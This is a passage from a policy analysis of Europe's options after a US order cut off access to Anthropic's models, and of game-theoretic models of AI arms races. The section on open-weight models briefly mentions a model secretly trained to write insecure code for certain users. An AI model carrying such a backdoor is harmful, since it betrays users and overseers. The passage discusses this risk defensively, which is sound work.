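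The custodian might be breaking American law by doing so, since US export controls can still apply to technology abroad. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) gives a comparable example from data law. In *King v. OVH*, a cloud company headquartered in the EU faced a Canadian order to produce data stored there. The Canadian authorities had leverage over OVH because it also does business in Canada. A custodian with no American business would have less to fear, although the US government could still deny it chips. A defence ministry might be the hardest custodian to pressure, unless it needed American weapons.

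The bigger obstacle is getting the weights, because Anthropic would be reluctant to hand them over and the US government could forbid the transfer with the same kind of letter it used in June.

A promise from the US government would be worth more than one from a company. European leaders asked for "trusted partner" status at the G7 summit five days after the order, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing models was in both sides' interest because Europe and America use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. In October it was still unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the American framework.

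An agreement could be modelled on the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June, which exempted a list of organisations. Washington and Brussels could agree in advance on a European list that includes ENISA, national cybersecurity agencies and power grid operators. The Commission has begun some of the preparation. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, said the EU's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI contains a blueprint for organising access and choosing trusted users (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

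Such a promise could also be withdrawn. The Commission believes that a joint statement of August 2025 guarantees the EU's access to advanced American chips. Less than a year later it was planning to ask Washington to confirm this, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports.

AI Frontiers argues that hosting data centres would at least make a cut-off less likely, because American companies would lose more. The June order is mixed evidence for this. The government issued it even though an American company would lose its two best products, but lifted it after 18 days. But The Future Society, a think tank whose report The Innovator summarises, warns that investments and access agreements can look like gifts while gradually reducing Europe's ability to decide for itself. A country that has given its scarce grid connections to American data centres has fewer left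 for its own.

Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wants to attract Anthropic's headquarters to the EU to change which government has authority over the company. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls this unrealistic. Even if the company moved, the US government could presumably use export controls to stop it from taking its model weights.

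### ASML, the European market and trade powers

Europe's best-known source of leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) proposes denying the United States new ASML machines if Europe has no access to advanced American models. If that fails, Boekestijn wants Europe to talk to China.

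A ban on deliveries of ASML's machines to the United States would do little harm to American AI developers, because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan. To hurt those developers, the Dutch would have to stop supplying TSMC, which is ASML's largest customer and also makes the Nvidia chips that Mistral uses. Even then, the machines already installed would keep working for a while. Withdrawing the engineers who maintain them would work faster, but still far more slowly than the June order.

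ASML also depends on the United States. Casteels (2026) notes in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that the light source in every EUV machine comes from an ASML division in San Diego, and that the company earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue in Europe. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government can control goods made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict ASML's sales whatever the Dutch government wants.

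The best evidence on ASML's political value comes from the 2022 to 2024 talks in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of older machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former officials from both sides. None of the American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the Foreign Direct Product Rule. They held it back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and several later wished they had pushed harder.

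The Dutch did get some concessions on timing. They agreed to new limits in January 2023, but ASML could ship some of the affected machines until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% to 29% in 2023. Dylan attributes most of the delay to a timetable both governments had agreed in advance.

Former officials may exaggerate how much control they had, and the Dutch never threatened to cut off American customers, so the interviews can't show how Washington would react to such a threat. They do suggest that having ASML isn't enough to make the United States cautious. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if the other side can't replace it, would lose more from a break, and can't force the country to give in by escalating elsewhere. ASML clearly meets only the first of these conditions.

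For now, the United States is putting pressure on Europe rather than the reverse. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would have officials press allied countries to match American controls on chip-making equipment and refuse to service machines at certain Chinese factories. Casteels reports that the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to comply before the United States imposed the controls itself. In the summer, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 it had made, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expected further American pressure on ASML's Chinese sales in November.

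**The European market** gives Europe some leverage because American developers need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. But Europe could hardly have answered the June order by banning Anthropic, since a ban would also have cut Europe off from the company's remaining models. It would have had to pressure other American companies, such as cloud providers, and hope that they lobbied the White House.

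**The anti-coercion instrument** is the EU's main legal means of applying such pressure. Regulation 2023/2675, in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. Using it takes several steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally for up to four months.
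2. The Council decides, normally within about two months, whether there is coercion. This takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
3. The EU tries to settle the matter by negotiation.
4. If that fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures after a vote by a committee of member states.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on exports, services, investment or intellectual property rights. The export limits matter for ASML because, as Casteels points out, each member state normally decides its own export controls, which lets Washington deal with The Hague alone.

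The instrument would have been useless in June. The order demanded nothing from the EU, and Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, finds no sign that Washington meant to single Europe out, so the order was not coercion in the regulation's sense. It also ended long before the Commission would have had to finish its examination. The instrument would fit a case in which the US government withheld the next Claude until the EU stopped fining American platforms.

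Even then, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland could together block the decision, and all four have a lot to lose in a trade war with the United States. The US government could respond by imposing tariffs, limiting chips or cloud services, or casting doubt on its military commitments. Europe relies on foreign companies for most of its digital technology, so it would probably suffer more than the United States in the first months. Trade threats may deter Washington from deliberately cutting off access in a dispute over European policy, because it would have to weigh the gains against the losses. But they can't prevent a cut-off like the one in June, when US officials weren't considering the effect on Europe.

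### Open-weight models as insurance

A ministry running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected on 12 June. A company using Fable 5 could have switched to a downloaded model the same evening if it had one ready. In AI Frontiers' view, few tasks in the European economy outside cyber defence needed Anthropic's best models in June.

By Raschka's measure, the best downloadable model was still only about three months behind the closed ones in early December. In autumn measurements, the lag in hacking skills was about twice as long, so downloadable models are the weakest fallback in cybersecurity, where Europe most needs the best model.

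Hidden flaws are harder to guard against. A developer might have trained a model to write subtly insecure code for certain users, or the model might have a defect that no one has noticed. The developer of a hosted model can repair a known flaw for all users at once, but each operator of a downloaded model has to replace its own copy, and some never will. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese models replaces one dependency with another. Europe would still depend on Chinese developers for future versions and be exposed to hidden influence, but nobody could switch off the copies it had already downloaded.

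Developers could stop releasing open models for commercial as well as political reasons. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy* points out that Meta ended its open Llama series in April 2026 by releasing a closed model, and that in May Alibaba released Qwen 3.7 Max only as a hosted service. Kilo sells AI coding tools, but both releases are public record. Kilo also reports that Beijing is discussing limits on open models. If all releases stopped tomorrow, the copies already in Europe would remain useful for office work for years, but within perhaps a year they would be of little use against an attacker with a new model.

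Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three trillion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 19 chips, which means three standard eight-chip servers. At the $60,000 per installed chip implied by Mistral's loan, those servers would cost about $1.4 million. A large hospital group could afford this, but a single copy can serve only a limited number of people at once. If every Kimi user in Europe relied on rented copies and all of Claude's European customers joined them on the same day, there would not be enough chips. Governments that want this insurance therefore have to reserve computing capacity as well as download the model.

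They also need people who can adapt a model and test it. Lawfare recommends building skills in further training and fine-tuning, along with good national datasets and shared computers, rather than competing at the frontier. These skills would be useful with a Chinese, French or Swiss model, so depending on any one of them would be less risky.

### Pooling with other middle powers

"Middle powers" here means countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU's larger members, which matter in AI but can't match the United States or China on their own. Proposals for them to cooperate have multiplied since late 2025 and fall into three groups.

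**A shared laboratory** would let several countries split the cost of developing new models. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, and ECFR's *Capability club* suggested early in 2026 that other middle powers set up similar programmes and link them. It recommended looking for new technical approaches instead of copying the American ones. The laboratory that seven European countries launched in December 2026 has a similar purpose. Anton Leicht estimates that a more ambitious version, in which a group of allied democracies would build their own frontier models, would cost about $500 billion over four years. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he doubts that it will happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project that the United States could disrupt.

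A cheaper option is **shared compute**. ECFR proposes that the EU open its planned gigafactories to other middle powers in return for a contribution and access to their machines, such as those of Britain's AI Research Resource. Sharing would help most if a dispute affected only some members, since the others could lend them capacity. It would help much less if the United States stopped selling chips to all of them.

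**A purchasing bloc** would negotiate with developers on behalf of many governments. AI Frontiers suggests pooling procurement as European countries did for the Eurofighter combat aircraft. That process was slow, as the Eurofighter consortium dates from 1986 and the aircraft entered service in 2003. Buying access to an existing model is much simpler than designing an aircraft, but if governments take even a year to agree on terms, the model will be outdated. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes a smaller group of India, France and Japan that could threaten to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricted access, a threat that is credible for office software but not for cyber defence.

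None of these arrangements was in place on 12 June. A shared pool of computers running open-weight models would have helped members keep routine services going. A purchasing bloc would have failed, as ENISA did, to obtain a model that its supplier was forbidden to deliver, but it could have given Washington a single list of organisations to exempt. Dada argues that the bloc would have more bargaining power than any single member, since South Korea makes memory chips, Japan makes chip-making equipment, and Canada and Norway have plenty of energy. However, the United States could break up the bloc by offering one country early access.

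So far, middle powers have found it easier to agree on safety than on access to models. Twenty countries and the EU issued a joint statement in the autumn calling for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland led it, but Britain, which has some of the best testers of AI models, did not sign. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements. This would give the group practice in bargaining together, but it would not settle whether Washington lets the companies supply them.

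### Pax Silica

The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in late 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. It has 24 participants, including the EU. Members get a forum for coordinating supply chains, and the declaration mentions "efforts to partner on strategic stacks", as Kerry reports. The European Commission expects Pax Silica to bring new opportunities for European companies and says that such cooperation will contribute to technological sovereignty (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

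The Commission signed up to Pax Silica in late June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. The decision is easier to understand for chips than for models, because Europe can't make the advanced chips it needs and wants a say in how the supply chain works. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports critics' view that Europe has tied itself to an American-designed system, including American export controls. France feared that Washington would use the initiative to divide the member states, and the Commission promised to keep the Council informed and preserve European unity.

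The declaration is not legally binding, so it gives members no legal right to regain access to a model they have lost. Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore and Britain had all joined before the order of 12 June, but the order made no exception for their citizens.

### Choosing between the options

| Option | Speed | Cost | Protection against a cut-off | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
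| Contracts and investment | Months to negotiate, years to build data centres | Mostly private money, but also scarce land and power | Good against commercial decisions, poor against a US order | On the developer and the US government |
| Counter-leverage | Six months or more for the anti-coercion instrument | Low to prepare, possibly very high to use | Some against a deliberate cut-off, none against an accidental one | On American chips, cloud services and parts for ASML |
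| Open-weight models | Hours, if the model and machines are ready | About $1.4 million in hardware per copy, plus staff | Strong for the version already downloaded | On new releases, new chips and the developer's honesty |
| Pooling | Years for a laboratory, perhaps a year for joint purchasing | From modest fees to $500 billion | Little so far | On partners and American chips |

Which option deserves the most effort depends partly on how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues call this gap the "frontier premium". If the premium stays small, downloaded models will cover most needs. If it grows while progress is fast, the United States will have more reason to restrict its models and Europe will have more to lose. They consider control of chokepoints valuable in almost every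 future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Dylan's interviews suggest that Europe would first have to make ASML less dependent on American parts, which would take many years.

Open-weight models are the obvious place to start, because a government can prepare them without anyone's permission and they would have worked in June. They are also cheap enough for a ministry to keep one in reserve while using an American model every day. Contracts and joint purchasing are worth pursuing for better terms and for a list of exempt organisations, but they do not guarantee access.

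The four options leave a gap in cyber defence, because none of them could have given ENISA a model as good as Mythos 5 on 13 June. A copy of the weights held in Europe would have done so, but neither Anthropic nor the US government has offered one. The most realistic substitute is an exemption agreed with Washington in advance, which the EU would have to negotiate while relations are good.

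## What an AI arms race is and how states are drawn into one

A European government might stockpile models, build data centres or prepare trade threats just to protect itself. Other governments can see these measures but not the motive behind them, and may respond with measures of their own. If enough governments react this way and take less care over safety to keep up, they are in an arms race.

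### Arms races, markets and finishing lines

An AI arms race is competition in which states speed up AI development mainly because they fear a rival's lead, and accept more risk to do so. A government that shortens a safety review because China might get ahead is racing, whereas one that pays for data centres for economic growth is pursuing industrial policy. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The article warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

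Several companies can prosper while competing for customers, but states that fear each other care about relative strength. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient for how intense the rivalry is. If the coefficient is 1 and both states double their capability from 10 to 20, they have spent money and taken risks but are exactly as secure as before. Two companies that did the same would both have better products to sell.

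A race with a finishing line, such as a race for a patent, ends when someone wins the prize for arriving first. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 had no finishing line. Many writers on AI assume that an AI race has one, usually at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks, or at superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* identifies the prize that drives such a race as a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one country to make its values dominate the world's future. Without such a prize, a state a few months behind can catch up later and has much less reason to gamble.

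### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours. Britain, by contrast, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they often overlooked how easily their own navy could hold German colonies and trade hostage.

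The severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. Land-based nuclear missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or strike the other side's missiles first, so a build-up looked threatening whatever its purpose. Missiles on submarines were of little use against other submarines, so each superpower could add more without putting the other's at risk.

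If attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, even peaceful states have to arm like aggressors. Jervis calls this "doubly dangerous". If defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival did, so each round of arming is smaller than the last and the build-up fades out. If attack has the advantage but others can recognise defensive weapons, peaceful states can show their intentions, though they still have to watch their neighbours closely. States are safest when defence has the advantage and others can recognise defensive weapons.

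Leaders act on their beliefs about these conditions, which can be badly wrong. In 1914 most European governments expected the attacker to win quickly, which gave them a reason to strike first. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

### Both tests applied to AI

AI does badly on the first test because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for a bank to repair can find the same flaws for an intruder. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, and a foreign government could not have told from outside which was running in a data centre. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. One of its proposals is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish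 military from civilian applications. However, some measures, such as repairing software or making sure power stations can run without a network connection, are plainly defensive and give other countries no reason to feel threatened.

The second test gives a mixed result. An intruder needs only one unrepaired flaw, so a defender has to worry about all of them. But repairing a flaw stops every attacker who would have used it, and Project Glasswing showed how much defenders can gain from a head start. AI therefore probably favours defence where organisations have early access to the best models and enough engineers, and favours attack almost everywhere else.

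Nobody knows whether a much more capable AI would favour attack or defence. Attack would have a huge advantage if the AI could disable a rival's forces before they could respond, but a large lead in AI would be worth less if nuclear forces stayed secure. Governments that believe a lead in AI would be decisive may act as Europe's governments did in 1914, whether or not they are right.

### Two games with different ways out

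Jervis uses two games to show why states that would both gain from restraint may still race. In the table, higher numbers are better, and only their relative size matters.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

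In the **prisoner's dilemma**, a government always does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Trust doesn't change this, because even a government certain that its rival will hold back gains by racing. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by holding back.

The **stag hunt** takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag, but will chase a rabbit if the others seem likely to leave. In this game, a state does best to show restraint if its rival does too, so its choice depends on how likely the rival is to do so. If that probability is *p*, the average payoff is 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one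 half.

If the government puts the probability that its rival will show restraint at 0.6, restraint earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and racing earns 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2, so the government restrains itself. If the probability falls to 0.4, restraint earns 1.6 and racing earns 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the government races, although its preferences have not changed. Even an ambiguous intelligence report could cause such a fall. The rival may then notice the change and lower its own estimate that the government will show restraint, which makes the rival more likely to race, as the government feared.

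*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a condition that determines which game two equal countries are playing. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one country hurries, the cautious one still has a chance *x* of finishing first. Hurrying alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before any harm is counted. If either country hurries, both suffer a harm *c* from the dangers of AGI built in haste. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and in a game like the stag hunt if it is smaller.

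For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, hurrying alone is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A shared cost of 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. A shared cost of 2 makes mutual restraint stable, but only if each country believes the probability that the other will restrain is above 1.2 ÷ 2, or 0.6.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence puts states in the second kind of game, a trust dilemma. It contends that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to cause a great-power war, a loss of control or damage to liberal democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. But a decisive advantage also raises *A* − *B*, the reward for getting there first. The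 dispute is therefore about whether the danger grows faster than the reward, and logic alone cannot settle it.

Some laboratory leaders describe their own position as a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back if all the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are better evidence of a stag hunt than a general wish for everyone to slow down, which a player in a prisoner's dilemma would share. However, they committed the speakers to nothing and came from companies, not governments.

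### When every other state must restrain

Restraint is harder to sustain when it depends on more than one rival. Suppose a state in the stag hunt gets 4 from restraint only if all the others restrain too, and each does so independently with a probability of 0.9. With one other state, the chance that restraint holds is 0.9. With six it is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and with seven it is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. With seven others, restraint therefore earns an average of 4 × 0.9⁷, or about 1.91, while racing earns about 1.96, so even a state that would prefer mutual restraint does better by racing.

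The calculation overstates the problem if most of those states could never reach the frontier, because a state without enough chips threatens nobody by racing. States' choices are also not independent, because they watch one another. A treaty that they all trust would make every state more likely to hold back, though one visible breach could reduce that likelihood for all of them.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

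*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of how competition can lead developers to take fewer precautions. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

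A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds risk without any benefit. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

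The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each is less likely to win without taking risks with safety. More enmity between teams also raises the danger, because each team then minds losing more. A higher *µ* lowers it, because skill then matters more than the speed gained by taking risks.

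Surprisingly, teams in this model are never safer with information about capabilities than without it. A leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no particular rival to fear. When enmity and *µ* are both low, two teams are safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own, but this order can reverse. When each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is very high, adding teams can reduce the danger. With *µ* at 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

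These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, equal enmity between all the teams and no chance to react once a rival has moved. It also assumes that safety precautions always slow a team down, and that a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster.

### What later models change

Newer models mostly keep the basic danger but differ on what restrains a racer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of an enormous disaster may not restrain a country, because the loss appears identically in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision. In the RAND model, that reasoning applies when the rival is already hurrying, because both countries then suffer the loss *c* whatever the first country does, and its size is irrelevant. If the rival is holding back, a country can still avoid *c* by holding back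 too. Fear of disaster therefore restrains only governments that think their own restraint would help prevent it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. For two equal states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and each pauses whatever the other does if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between the thresholds, a pause lasts only as long as each state trusts the other. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

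Two of the paper's contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also assumes that a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" means continuing with full precautions. This makes restraint look like a smaller sacrifice than a real moratorium would be.

Other models let rivals respond to each other over time, which changes the result about information. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can stop for good, but each learns of the other's decision only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues examined the effect of knowing how strong a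 rival is, whereas these papers are mainly about seeing what a rival does. A treaty inspector who could confirm that training had stopped, without revealing how good the models were, would address both concerns.

Transparency doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* finds that when trust is moderate, quicker detection can give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, since states compete less when they discover they are far apart but more when they discover they are close.

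Repeated dealings can also support restraint, because a country that cheats can expect its rival to race in response. But in the RAND model the game ends when AGI arrives, so the threat of later punishment weakens as AGI seems closer. Restraint then becomes harder to sustain at the time it may matter most.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI.

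There is much less evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. An unsafe choice moved players 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned them more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The 338 players analysed were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these last comparisons, and the players were individuals risking only their own results. The pattern still fits the idea that fear of a rival can affect choices more than the size of the risk does.

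### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They suggested looking for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have since promoted the idea of a race with China through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One of its examples is the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the threat of Chinese dominance to oppose AI safety regulation.

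Describing a rivalry as a race can obscure the option that neither side competes. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

Still, the word "race" often describes something real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected actual changes in strategy, including China's plans for global leadership in AI. How much harm the language does depends on which game states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, governments would race whatever anyone called it. In a stag hunt, if speeches lower the chance governments give to their rivals' restraint from 0.6 to 0.4, they can start a race that would not otherwise have happened. Since nobody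 knows for certain which game it is, officials have good reason to be careful with the word.

### A general technology rather than a weapon

AI also translates letters, designs medicines and runs factories, so comparing it with missiles can be misleading. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, subtitled "The Race That Isn't One", describes AI as reshaping both industrial production and military doctrine. The difference matters because a country can gain a great deal from a technology it did not invent. The RAND report cites evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China puts more effort into spreading their use.

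If most of the benefit comes from using AI rather than from developing it first, the second country to develop it loses little. In the earlier example, raising *B* from 4 to 9 cuts the gain from hurrying alone from 1.2 to 0.2, and even a small shared danger then outweighs it. This is a good argument that racing would be unwise, but states may still race. AI's wide usefulness also worsens the security dilemma, because a data centre built for hospitals can quickly be switched to military work.

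### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could deter states from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. A state that tried would have to expect rivals to disrupt the project, for example with cyberattacks. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say this form of deterrence may soon exist and could be made stable, and that they are not advocating attacks.

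Such a threat could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If likely sabotage reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, a state would do better to show restraint, for a payoff of 3, as long as the other state did the same. Mutual trust could then lead both to restraint.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because deterrence by sabotage works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Submarine missiles made the Cold War more stable because neither side could destroy them. A country that buried its data centres or improved their security would undermine deterrence by sabotage, even if it only wanted to keep out thieves. States would also have to agree on which projects were dangerous enough to attack, and would need powerful hacking tools, which would alarm other states. Shared dangers could give states a further reason to hold back. Another RAND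 study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This follows Jervis's observation that states which can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. Resilience would not help in a prisoner's dilemma unless it made restraint at least as good as racing. In the stag hunt, raising the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers the trust needed for restraint from one half to one third. A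 government that put its rival's chance of restraint at 0.4 would then have an expected payoff of 1.9 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it would no longer have a reason to race.

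## Whether access restrictions and sovereignty policies speed up the race

A government that fears losing access to foreign AI can prepare to manage without it, or it can build frontier models of its own. If enough governments build, restrictions on access could speed up the arms race. The argument has five steps:

1. A state restricts access to its models.
2. Other states conclude that they can't rely on it.
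3. They pay for models of their own.
4. More developers compete near the frontier.
5. Each developer has less reason to be careful or to agree on limits.

The steps become a feedback loop if the first state responds to its new rivals with further restrictions. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps the causes and effects of this kind of competition in a diagram, and predicts that more countries will seek sovereignty as AI becomes more capable. The model is qualitative, so it can show how a loop might work but not whether any step is strong enough to matter.

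### Plans from before and after the June order

Politicians reacted to the order within days. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) describes the same debate reviving in India.

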